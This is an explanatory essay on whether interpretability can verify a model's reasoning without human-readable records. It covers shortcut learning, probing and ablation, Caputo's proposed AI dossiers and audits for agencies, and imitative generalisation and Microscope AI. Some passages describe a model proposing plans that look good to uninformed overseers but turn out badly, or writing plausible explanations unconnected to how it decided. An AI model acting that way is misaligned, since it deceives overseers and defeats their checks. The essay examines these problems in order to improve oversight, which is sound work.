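# Can Interpretability Verify a Model's Reasoning Without Records That Humans Can Review?

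## What is to be verified, and what counts as a record

Machine-learning models learn from examples, so they end up following rules that nobody wrote down. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its insides. Some researchers think it can show directly what a model relies on. Others think people still need a written record they can read, question and keep. A made-up example about dogs illustrates most of their disagreement.

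Suppose a developer trains an image classifier (a program that takes a photograph and returns a label) to name dog breeds, and every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. The classifier could learn that a husky is a big, fluffy dog rather like a wolf, or that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has a lot of white pixels. Both rules label every training photograph correctly, so accuracy on those photographs can't show which one the classifier learned. The difference appears only when a husky is photographed on grass. This example is from *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a research proposal that grew out of work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. According to the proposal, a neural network's design probably doesn't favour the sensible rule, but a person's background knowledge does.

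*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a real version with the animals swapped. The experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow. Twelve students named snow as a possible factor, and ten said they trusted the classifier. After the students saw explanations marking the parts of each picture that counted towards the label, 25 named snow and only three still trusted the classifier. The sample was small and the flaw was planted, but more than half of the students missed it before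 seeing the explanations, despite their training and the two revealing mistakes.

The developer could photograph some huskies on grass, but that works only if someone realizes that grass matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical outputs may be running very different computations, one of which relies on a brittle shortcut. This is why researchers want to look inside models.

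### What is in the model and what the model uses

A model's internals include its weights and its activations. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every photograph. The activations are the numbers the model computes when it processes a particular photograph. An analyst checking whether the husky classifier detects snow could start with either.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has been studied through both its activations and its weights. An earlier method ran a large image collection through CLIP and compared the resulting activations with verbal concepts, so its findings depended partly on which images were in the collection. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) analysed the weights without using any images. They split the weight matrix of each attention head (a component that moves information between parts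 of an image) into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to. Many of the directions matched recognisable concepts such as colours, textures, locations and backgrounds. The result is a list of what a head can write, but what it writes for a given photograph also depends on the photograph.

Even if the analyst finds information about snow inside the classifier, it doesn't follow that the classifier uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 respectively and adds the results to get its output. For inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Anyone can read *i* + *j* off the first value with perfect accuracy, but changing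 that value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9 because the network multiplies it by 0.

Analysts usually read information out of a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. But Barez and colleagues explain that this information may be left over from earlier processing, and later parts of the model may not use it.

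This also happens in trained networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on pictures with two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. In training, the digit always agreed with the correct label. When the researchers mixed the halves up, accuracy in the worst group of pictures was 0%, because the network relied only on the digit. Yet a simple probe could recover the bottom half from the network's activations with high accuracy when that half showed clothing or another digit, though cars and trucks proved too hard. An analyst who looked for "coat" in that network would have found it, but would have been wrong to report that the network used it to classify the pictures.

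The same researchers ran an experiment much closer to the husky case. They used a dataset called Waterbirds, in which each picture combines a bird with a separate background, and trained a network on a version where every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Its accuracy fell as low as 38.4% on mismatched pictures. On plain grey backgrounds it was 94%, almost as good as a network trained only on birds against grey, so the network had learned to tell the birds apart. Its score for a picture was roughly a score for the bird plus a score for the background, and the background score often outweighed the bird score. The husky classifier could also have learned both rules, so it is more useful to ask how much each rule contributes to the label than which rule it learned.

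### Reliance and how to test for it

A model relies on a pattern if changing that pattern inside the model would change its output in the predicted way. This is a causal claim, so it needs a causal test. The most common is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the model's computation and seeing what changes. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that if a language model relies on an encoding to make its predictions, removing that encoding should make the predictions worse.

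For the husky classifier the test might go like this. The analyst trains a probe for snow, which yields a direction $w$ in the space of activations. For each photograph, with activations $h$, the analyst subtracts whatever lies along that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The rest of the model then runs as normal on $\tilde{h}$. If the classifier relies on snow, the husky score should drop for huskies on snow, and the classifier should stop mistaking poodles on snow for huskies. The analyst should also remove a random direction for comparison, since almost any damage to a model changes its output.

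A cruder option is to blur the snow in the photograph. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both blurring and feature suppression on an aircraft classifier, but treats them as separate tests. Blurring shows whether a region of the picture matters, while suppressing an internal feature (a component of the activations that represents some recognisable pattern) shows whether that feature matters. The distinction has practical importance for the husky photograph, because blurring its lower half also blurs the dog's legs.

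*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports an internal test of this kind on a real shortcut. Freight cars in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often have graffiti on them, and the researchers traced a model's "freight car" label back to features for containers, wheels and graffiti. They ablated the graffiti feature, along with shortcut features for six other classes. The model then got better at separating pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the shortcut. Its average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). This is decent evidence that the model had been relying on the shortcuts and didn't need them.

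Ablation can also show that a probe relies on features the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's open language models. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. This is a small preprint about a single probe, so the exact figures are tentative, but the gap is what the toy network would lead us to expect.

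An ablation that changes the output as predicted is good evidence that the model relies on what was removed, but a null result is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the analyst removes the snow direction and the output doesn't change, the classifier may not have been using snow, or it may have a second way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues warn about this, and about removals that leave some of the information behind or take out other things with it.

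We can therefore judge an explanation by whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. Most people would find "it has thick fur and pointed ears" a plausible explanation for the label "husky", but it is faithful only if the model produced that label because of the fur and ears.

### Three kinds of record

A record is a document, fixed at a known time, that someone other than its author can read, question and keep. A model's raw internals don't qualify, because nobody can question several million numbers by reading them, but an analyst's dated write-up of an ablation does. Three quite different kinds of document meet this definition, and people arguing about whether AI systems need "records" often switch from one kind to another.

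A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. A plain image classifier doesn't write one, but a chatbot that accepts photographs can. Given a photo of a dog in snow, its trace might mention a thick coat, pointed ears and a wolfish face, and conclude that the dog is a husky. If the trace also mentioned the snow, the reader would have a reason to check whether the snow affected the answer. When it mentions only the dog, the reader can't yet tell much, because the model might write the same sentences even if its answer depended entirely on the snow.

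A written account of what the model has learned covers all the photographs at once, much like a field guide with an entry for each breed. An analyst who has examined the internals could write it, or a second model could. It could also come from imitative generalisation, the proposal that the husky example comes from, which searches for instructions that people find believable and that also fit the labelled photographs. A person who had never heard of huskies could use the guide to label one on grass, and could object to a line about white pixels. But this wouldn't show whether the classifier follows the guide. Notes attached to parts of the network have the same problem. Someone could attach the note "husky detector" to the part that detects snow, and nothing would look wrong on the training photographs.

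System documentation is what developers and operators write about a system: its purpose, data, design choices, tests, changes and logs. For the husky classifier, it might show where the photographs came from, whether anyone tested the classifier on grass, and which version was running on a given day. A careful reader could work out from it that the training data did not separate the two rules. That would be a good reason to worry, but it would not show which rule the classifier learned. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used the Waterbirds pictures, whose training set ties the bird to the background. The three image models it tested (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) did not seem to learn this shortcut, although someone who had read only the description of the data would have expected them to. The researchers had no explanation for the result.

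### Two purposes

People want records, or want to do without them, for two purposes. The first is to find out what the model relies on. This is a factual question about the model's internals, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks or whether anybody is to blame.

The other purpose is to hold someone answerable for how the model is used. Suppose a dog pound uses the classifier to match strays with reports of lost pets, and a husky picked up from someone's lawn never gets matched. The owner will want to know who chose the photographs, whether anyone noticed the snow in them, and who decided the classifier was ready to use. The owner can't learn any of this from an ablation, which is one reason some laws require developers to keep documentation. But even a full set of signatures doesn't help much with the first purpose, since everyone who signed may have been unaware of the snow.

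Readers also need different things from interpretability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a developer can use a finding about mechanisms to change a model's design, while a clinician needs to know which features a diagnosis rests on in order to justify it. A policymaker works from summaries of whether the whole system is fair or complies with the rules. The researchers conclude that interpretability research should specify who can act on its findings and what those people could do. An ablation result that satisfies the developer may be of no use to the pound's customers.

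There are four main positions on whether people can do without records:

- Inspection can replace written records, because a good enough examination of the internals shows what a model relies on.
- A model's knowledge has to be written out in a form that people can read and judge before they can supervise it.
- Accountability needs records whatever inspection shows.
- An explanation can be a formal object that a machine checks and that nobody ever reads.

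## The case that inspection can replace written records

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, makes a detailed argument for this position from administrative law, the rules that govern how public agencies make decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American courts rely on paperwork because they can't check an official's actual reasoning, and that AI might eventually let them check a model's. Caputo posted the working paper in February 2026 and later revised it.

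### Why courts read paperwork

In 1887 Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had to decide whether railroad rates were reasonable. Judges didn't know enough railroad economics to tell whether its decisions were correct. In 1913 the Supreme Court held that courts couldn't review the commission's conclusions, but could check whether it had enough evidence and had followed proper procedures. Caputo thinks that each time government became more technical, courts again checked evidence and procedures instead of reviewing conclusions, and that paperwork has grown as a result. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standard for particulate pollution in 2024, it took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

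Written records can still miss the real reason for a decision. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) gives an example. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA from considering economic costs when it sets national air-quality standards. An official might weigh the costs anyway, perhaps unconsciously, and then write a justification that leaves them out, so a judge who read the file would find nothing wrong with it.

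Caputo's argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can observe how an official reached a decision, and the official may not know either.
2. The law therefore demands written reasons and a file of evidence.
3. These hold officials to what they say they did. An experienced official can write reasons that survive review however she really decided.
4. Researchers can examine a model's computation in ways that they can't examine a brain's.
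5. If they get good enough at it, reviewers could check the actual grounds of a decision, and the law could drop some of the paperwork that stands in for that check.

Caputo presents the last step as conditional. He calls the technology nascent and its course speculative, and he accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models. Before relaxing the paperwork for a system, he would also require that its training has reliably given it the objectives that the statute sets.

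### How well people know their own reasons

Caputo supports the first step with a classic psychology paper, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, participants chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, the position of the stockings heavily influenced the choice, but nobody gave it as a reason. People systematically preferred the pair furthest to their right.

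The participants did not intend to deceive anyone, but they gave an explanation when "I don't know" would have been more accurate. An official writing up a decision could do the same in good faith, and record reasons that are plausible but wrong.

Other psychologists and philosophers have disputed the study for decades. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review selective and argued that the data could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted to hear. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. But *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a recent review, treats the main finding as established, though narrower than originally claimed. It also cites experiments in which researchers swapped the faces participants had just chosen. Participants missed many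 of the swaps and justified choices they hadn't made.

The stocking experiment is also a poor match for an official's work, since participants had no good reason to prefer any pair. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* studied decisions that involve weighing several factors, such as which home to rent. Participants described how they made their choices more accurately than observers did. The researchers caution that this may not be pure introspection, because people also remember their past choices and have theories about their own tastes.

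So it is too strong to say that officials don't know why they decide things, but Caputo can rely on the weaker claim that outsiders can't tell officials' accurate reports from their inaccurate ones. Even if an official describes her reasons correctly nine times out of ten, the person affected by the tenth decision can't tell that the description is wrong.

### A denied disability claim

The US Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, and a rejected claimant often gets only a form letter. Caputo suggests that a language model could write a more useful one. In his sample letter, the claimant learns that the medical evidence didn't show that their condition prevents sedentary work, that a vocational expert found jobs they could still do, and what evidence an appeal would need.

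This is a clear improvement on a form letter, provided that the reasons in it are the real ones. A human examiner's letter has the same weakness, as Caputo points out. But if a model made the decision as well as writing the letter, an analyst could in principle compare the two. (Experiments on reasoning traces, which a later section covers, give some grounds for expecting them to differ.)

To confirm the letter's explanation, the analyst would have to show that the model relied on the medical finding. This means finding the model's internal representation of the claimant's ability to do sedentary work, changing it to indicate a severe limitation, and seeing whether the denial becomes an approval. The analyst would then do the same for the vocational expert's finding. If neither change affects the decision, the letter's explanation is in doubt, although the model may also have had other sufficient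 grounds for the denial.

Inspection is better at confirming a stated reason than at ruling out an unstated one. Even if both tests succeed, the letter could be incomplete, because the model might also count the claimant's home town against them. Suppressing "home town" inside the model would test for that, but a null result would be weak evidence, as with the snow in the husky photographs. The analyst also can only suppress factors that somebody has thought of.

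That is a problem because courts largely want to rule out unstated reasons. The Regulatory Review explains that an American agency may not rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. It also describes a model Amazon built to pick job applicants, which penalised any CV that contained the word "women's". The team tried to neutralise the bias, then scrapped the project because it couldn't guarantee that no other bias remained.

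An analyst can do some of this work without looking inside the model, for example by submitting the same file twice with only the home town changed. This test doesn't work cleanly on a human examiner, who will remember the first file. Caputo also recommends testing a system's stated reasons against its behaviour in similar cases. Another advantage is that a correction to a model carries over to every case it handles, whereas the next claimant gains little when a court overturns one examiner's decision.

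Knowing the true reason for a decision also doesn't settle whether that reason was good. In 2016 the Arkansas health department hired a company to build an algorithm that assessed how much care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A perfect inspection would have confirmed that the algorithm relied on this, but somebody would still have had to read the reason and see that it was absurd.

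### The nearer-term proposals

Caputo doesn't want agencies to wait until interpretability matures. He makes three proposals that could start sooner, and all of them involve documents.

The first is a Model and System Dossier, a file that an agency would add to its official record when it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The Dossier would cover:

- what the system decides, and how much discretion the human reviewers have and actually use
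- where the data came from
- how well the system performs, including for different groups of people
- what happened when testers tried to make it fail
- how the agency monitors it, what has changed and who is responsible
- what the vendor refuses to disclose

The Dossier would also list whatever explanations the system can give for individual decisions, along with their known limitations. Caputo doesn't require the system to be fully interpretable. The Dossier is what the previous section called system documentation. A claimant could challenge a decision by pointing to a gap in the Dossier.

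The second proposal covers updates, since an agency that retrains its model may in effect change the rule it applies without telling anyone. Caputo would require the agency to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact whenever a change is material. A change could be material because approval rates move past a preset threshold, because it affects some groups differently, because the model has a new architecture, or because the model now decides on different grounds. In Caputo's example of different grounds, a model that relied heavily on work history relies on medical evidence after retraining. Claimants would need to know this to argue their cases. To detect such a shift, he suggests running a fixed set of test cases through both versions and comparing the activations.

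A made-up model shows why the comparison needs care. Say that the model represents each claim by two internal numbers, $h$ for work history and $m$ for medical evidence, and approves any claim that scores above 5:

$$\text{before: } 0.8h + 0.2m \qquad\qquad \text{after: } 0.2h + 0.8m$$

A claimant with $h = 8$ and $m = 2$ scores 6.8 before retraining and 3.2 after it. A claimant with $h = 2$ and $m = 8$ scores 3.2 before and 6.8 after. Each version approves one of the two, so the approval rate is the same. Because $h$ and $m$ also stay the same for each claimant, an analyst who compared only those activations would report no change, even though retraining reversed which of the two counts more. Retraining could also double $h$ and $m$ and halve their weights, which would change both activations without changing any decision.

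Something like the first case happens in real networks. Kirichenko and colleagues made their networks rely less on backgrounds by retraining only the last layer, which leaves the earlier activations unchanged. A better test would intervene on both versions. Raising $m$ by 1 adds 0.2 to the score before retraining and 0.8 after it, and claimants need to know about that change. In a real model, the analyst would first have to find the activations that carry the medical evidence and show that they represent the same thing in both versions.

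Caputo calls his third proposal "deference to audit". If an agency has kept its Dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had an independent party verify that the agency met the audit standards, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed. The auditors might work in the agency itself, in existing watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, or in a central office that reviews the highest-stakes systems. Caputo prefers this to making agencies explain each AI decision in ordinary legal terms, because he thinks those explanations would only show that the agency can give a plausible account.

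### Fewer records, or different authors?

Under these proposals, a disability case would still generate a lot of writing, including a letter to the claimant and the Dossier, change log and audit report that support it. Even comparing activations requires a stored set of test cases, results from the old version and someone's account of what counted as a shift. Caputo expects inspection results to go into this record as well. Courts would still review procedure, verifying that the agency had carried out a suitable analysis and that technical reviewers had checked it, which is close to how they already treat scientific evidence.

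Inspection would replace one kind of important record with another, written by a different person about a different subject. At present the examiner reports on her own thinking, and hardly anything can contradict her. In the future Caputo describes, an analyst would report on a test of the model, and a second analyst could repeat the test and disagree. If the methods work, that is a real gain, and it could make some defensive paperwork unnecessary.

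Caputo also keeps many procedures for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning. Public comment lets people take part, forces agencies to deliberate and helps make the result legitimate. He thinks these functions may matter more as governments use more AI. Some decisions depend on values, such as how much drug safety to give up for faster access to treatment. Inspection might reveal how a model makes that tradeoff, but it can't give the model the authority to make it. The law may not allow the model to make it alone, either. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, argues that the statute governing federal agencies plausibly requires substantive human involvement in making rules. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, and Solon Barocas, an information scientist, also want documentation of the human choices behind a model.

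Cost is also a concern. Caputo admits that it is odd to propose so much procedure in an article about how procedure stifles government. His defence is that audits, once designed, can run automatically across many systems and cases, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. He accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, the Dossier becomes one more layer of accumulated procedure and the proposal fails. He has no cost figures yet, and inspection looks expensive. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) described work on models' internal mechanisms as labour-intensive and unable to scale to the largest models.

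A paper from the company Lexsi Labs makes a similar case for private auditors, certifiers and insurers, who could use evidence from inside a model to check claims about its safety. Although the paper supports inspection, it also calls for models to produce unalterable logs that link each decision to the parts of the network behind it. It warns about "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

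Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Caputo as of October 2026. The Regulatory Review essay, written independently of his article, starts from the same observation about hidden human reasoning but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It argues that courts settled for reviewing procedure because government can't avoid using human officials, whereas it can avoid using AI. Human officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower protections and transparency laws encourage them to be candid. None of this applies to a model. But the essay assumes that an agency can't know what its model considered, an assumption Caputo hopes interpretability will overturn. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how well inspection works.

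The case for inspection also depends on whether anyone is allowed to inspect the model. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, a tool that reviewed more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. It ran mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government probably didn't fully know how the underlying model was trained. Staff who disagreed with the tool's recommendations had to justify their objections in writing. Caputo proposes writing audit rights into government contracts and letting courts examine trade secrets under a protective order. He says a vendor's system shouldn't make decisions about people's rights if it is too secret for anyone to evaluate.

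## The case that a model's knowledge must be written out for people

Caputo's proposals work best when a reviewer can immediately recognise a bad reason, such as cutting an amputee's care because they have no foot problems. But a model may learn things that its reviewers don't know, and then even an accurate report of its reasons might not help them. Because of this problem, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argue that people need the model's knowledge itself, in a form they can use. They propose a way to train for it.

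### Why asking the model isn't enough

Suppose a model that plans the diets and medicines for a large kennel has learned from millions of veterinary records that two common products damage dogs' kidneys if a dog takes both for years. A vet who has never heard of this reads a plan that combines them and sees nothing wrong. Barnes makes the general point in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that when overseers lack knowledge that a model has, the model can easily propose plans that look good to them and turn out badly.

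The vet could ask the model whether the plan is safe, but the answer depends on how the model learned to answer questions. Its developers could train it only on questions that people could answer. On those questions, a good vet's answer was also the true one, so a model that reports what it knows would have scored the same as a model that predicts what a vet would say. The two would give different answers only on a question like the kidney one, where the vet is wrong. The vet's opinion plays the same role here as the snow in the husky example.

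Barnes admits that this is a simplification, because developers can also train a model on questions where people can recognise a good answer but not produce one, or where an experiment would give the answer. She still doubts that such questions would cover everything a model might learn from its data.

### Imitative generalisation, step by step

Christiano (2020) described the original scheme in *Learning the prior*, and Barnes later simplified it. In Christiano's example, a developer has a set of past questions with known answers, *D*, and wants to forecast the answers to a set of future questions, *D*\*. A person could study *D* and make the forecasts if it were small, but not if it contains billions of examples. The usual approach is to train a network on *D* and hope that what it learns also holds for *D*\*.

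Christiano would instead search for a few pages of background material, *z*, that let a person forecast well without having studied *D*. The pages might contain some methods for extending trends, a few assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The best *z* is the one that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here Prior(*z*) measures how plausible a person finds *z* before considering the data, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability the person would assign to answer *y* for question *x* if they took *z* as true. The sum covers every example in *D*. The formula is Bayes's rule on a logarithmic scale.

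For the dog photographs, *z* is a field guide. The people involved know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. People compare pairs of candidate guides and pick the more plausible one. A model learns to predict their choices, because the search will cover more guides than anyone could read.
2. People look at one labelled photograph next to one guide, and judge how likely the label is if the guide is right. A model learns to predict these judgements too.
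3. A program searches for the guide with the highest total score. As the search reaches new kinds of guide, people judge some of those, and the developer retrains both models on the answers.
4. People use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass.
5. A final model learns to imitate those labels and deals with the remaining photographs.

Nobody has to think about more than one photograph at a time. The people with the guide have already extended the rule from snow to grass, and the final model never has to do so by itself because it trains on a random sample of the same photographs it will later label.

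### The husky case in numbers

The invented scores below are for two guides and 1,000 training photographs. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

| Guide | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog rather like a wolf | −40 | −100 | −140 |
| A picture shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels | −50 | −100 | −150 |

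Both guides fit the photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. A gap of 10 nats means that people consider the fur guide about 22,000 times as plausible as the snow guide (*e*¹⁰ ≈ 22,026).

The snow guide would win if it fitted the photographs better by more than 10 nats. Over 1,000 photographs, that is only 0.01 nats each, enough to raise the typical probability on the correct label from 90.5% to 91.4%.

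The extra fit could also come from a handful of hard pictures. Perhaps people with the fur guide can't tell huskies from malamutes, and give "husky" a probability of 50% for either. If all the malamutes were photographed indoors, people with the snow guide might give the huskies 95%. Each such husky would favor the snow guide by ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64 nats, and sixteen of them would outweigh the prior.

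Collecting more photographs of the same kind makes this worse, because the advantage in fit grows with the number of photographs while the prior gap stays at 10. More varied photographs would help. If the snow guide gives a husky on grass a probability of 1% and the fur guide gives it 90%, that one photograph lowers the snow guide's fit by 4.5 nats relative to the fur guide's. The human prior therefore offers some protection when nobody has such a photograph, but that protection is limited.

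A real search might well find a guide that mentions both features, such as "a fluffy, wolf-like dog, usually photographed on snow". It would fit the data about as well as the snow guide, and people would find it believable. Someone using it to label a husky on grass would probably still get the right answer, because they know that huskies aren't always on snow. The scheme is supposed to draw on this sort of common sense, which works for dogs because people already know a good deal about animals and photographs. It is much less clear how to help a person understand, let alone judge, instructions for protein folding, one of Barnes's examples.

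### Whether the final model follows the guide

A field guide doesn't show whether an existing classifier follows it. Imitative generalisation avoids this problem by having people produce the labels from the guide, instead of using the existing classifier. The labels therefore come from the guide, and a guide that misleads people will score badly on *D*. If a model instead made predictions and also wrote explanations, which people marked for plausibility, nothing would tie the explanations to the predictions. The model could get full marks for plausible explanations that didn't describe how it made its predictions.

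But the final model is still a neural network that nobody has read. In the comments under Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised the possibility of a model that trains on *N* human answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, with a 1 in 10*N* chance of giving a catastrophic answer on each. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that training on a random sample guarantees only good average quality, and that rare failures need some other remedy. He replied that without the model's knowledge, overseers couldn't even tell which answers were bad. Inspection would therefore still have a role under his scheme.

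### A network with labels on its parts

A text guide may also be the wrong format. Barnes expects that writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an enormous amount of text, and that people learn dog breeds more easily from seeing dogs than from descriptions of them. She therefore considers a version in which *z* is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". The search adjusts the network and the notes together to maximise the same total as before. A person then labels a photograph by running the network and checking whether the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears, a tail and paws become active.

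The advantage is that some parts of the network can stay unexplained. Barnes asks us to imagine a blind person labelling the pictures. With only a text guide, they would have to calculate where the edges are in each picture, pixel by pixel. A network whose parts reliably detect floppy ears and fluffy coats would let them label the pictures without knowing how it detects those features.

The notes must then be true, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would go unnoticed on the training photographs. Barnes relies on the prior to prevent this, because people also judge whether the network's structure fits its notes. If they saw that a "snow detector" could activate the "husky detector" without any evidence of ears, tail or coat, they would reject the arrangement as implausible.

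That works if the snow detector is labelled correctly. If it is labelled "white fur", the wiring looks sensible, and the training photographs don't reveal the error because every husky in them appears with snow. The scoring may even favour such mistakes, since it rewards labels that people find believable. An analyst could catch this one by running the network on a photograph of an empty snowfield, where a detector for white fur should not activate. The analyst could also suppress the detector and check whether the labels the network assigns change. These are the causal tests from the first section, so the annotated version needs them too. They are fairly easy for fur and snow, but it is harder to think of a comparable test case for a concept that people don't have.

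### Microscope AI

Chris Olah developed the idea of Microscope AI while he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), noting that the post was his own interpretation. The developer trains a network to predict data in the ordinary way. Researchers then study its internals to work out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. They never use the network's outputs or let it act in the world. Olah compares this with how people use Google Translate. They normally use it for its translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it.

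In the kennel example, researchers would look inside the trained model, find the fact about kidneys and tell the vet, who would write the plan. The model itself would make no proposals, so the vet wouldn't have to trust any. Barnes adds that researchers could spot a concept that generalises badly before anyone used it.

She sees the two schemes as converging, since both need an object that people can understand and that contains what a network knows. Imitative generalisation searches for such an object directly, while Microscope AI trains a network and then tries to extract one. Imitative generalisation can be competitive only if its search is nearly as easy as ordinary training, and Christiano thought it could be much harder. Microscope AI leaves training unchanged, but extracting the knowledge is difficult. If that fails, the developer still has a powerful model and an obvious temptation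 to use it directly. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and had more hope for using interpretability to audit models before release.

The account that researchers extract from a network also has to be faithful to that network, a requirement that doesn't apply to a text guide people use in place of a network. Olah was unusually optimistic that researchers could extract a faithful account. He imagined turning the network into code that people could understand, much like decompiling a program. The code might be as big as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but he thought researchers could produce it if they were willing to examine every neuron.

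Olah's team built the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the significant neurons in several image networks. Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. This was an encouraging early result, but people already knew how to distinguish dog breeds. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because stronger models form clearer concepts, and then harder again as those concepts became alien to people.

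### Does a readable account exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a usable account of a large model probably doesn't exist. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is around a billion times smaller. They reason that if such a short text could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller too. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

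They also compare models with people, who often can't explain even why they chose a parking space. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we know more than we can tell". If people can't write out their own knowledge, it is ambitious to expect a full written version of a model's.

Their argument about exceptions seems more worrying for safety. Researchers can summarise a model by its main features, but a summary leaves out the unusual cases, and much of a model's complexity is there to handle them. A field guide that works for 99 dogs in 100 is good, but an account of a medical model that leaves out one patient in 100 may have left out the patients whom the model harms.

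Christiano and Olah never asked for *z* to be as short as a paragraph, so the point about length is weaker than it looks. In a later comment on his post, Christiano wrote that he expected *z* to be about the size of the network's weights. He also conceded that finding such a *z* seemed really hard and might just restate the original problem. He thought a *z* that could compete with a network would have to look quite a lot like a network's weights.

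Nobody could read an account that long without help. In his original post, Christiano imagined *z* as a library. Two AI systems would assume that everything in the library is true, debate what to predict about a case, and cite short passages to a human judge. The judge would need to understand almost none of the rest. Christiano doubted that one continuous text would work at this scale, and preferred a tree in which each entry explains something complicated in terms of slightly simpler entries, down to ones that a person can read directly.

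People already use records in roughly this way. No lawyer has read all of the law, but a lawyer can look up a section and dispute what it means. The reader of a model's library, though, would depend on an AI system to find the right section. Barnes notes that this system would itself have to be aligned and able to handle all of *z*. Debate is supposed to reduce this dependence, because if one system hides an awkward passage, its opponent has a reason to cite it. When Christiano made the proposal, he said it was not yet clear whether debate would work at all.

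The other reply is to leave parts of the model unexplained and check their labels, as in the case of the blind person. This considerably weakens the comparison with tacit knowledge, because most people can't explain how they recognise an ear, but others can test whether they do it reliably. This approach handles exceptions less well. A part labelled "ear" might respond correctly to almost every photograph but fail on a breed with cropped ears. Before people could safely rely on the label, someone would have to find the failures and write them down, and the account would start getting longer again.

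Checking labels can also take a lot of work. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers needed months of intensive effort to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Newer methods train a second model to describe activations in words, which is far quicker. A later section considers whether those descriptions are true. Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside models, but they would work with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to change a model's behaviour, and give up on a complete account built from the smallest parts.

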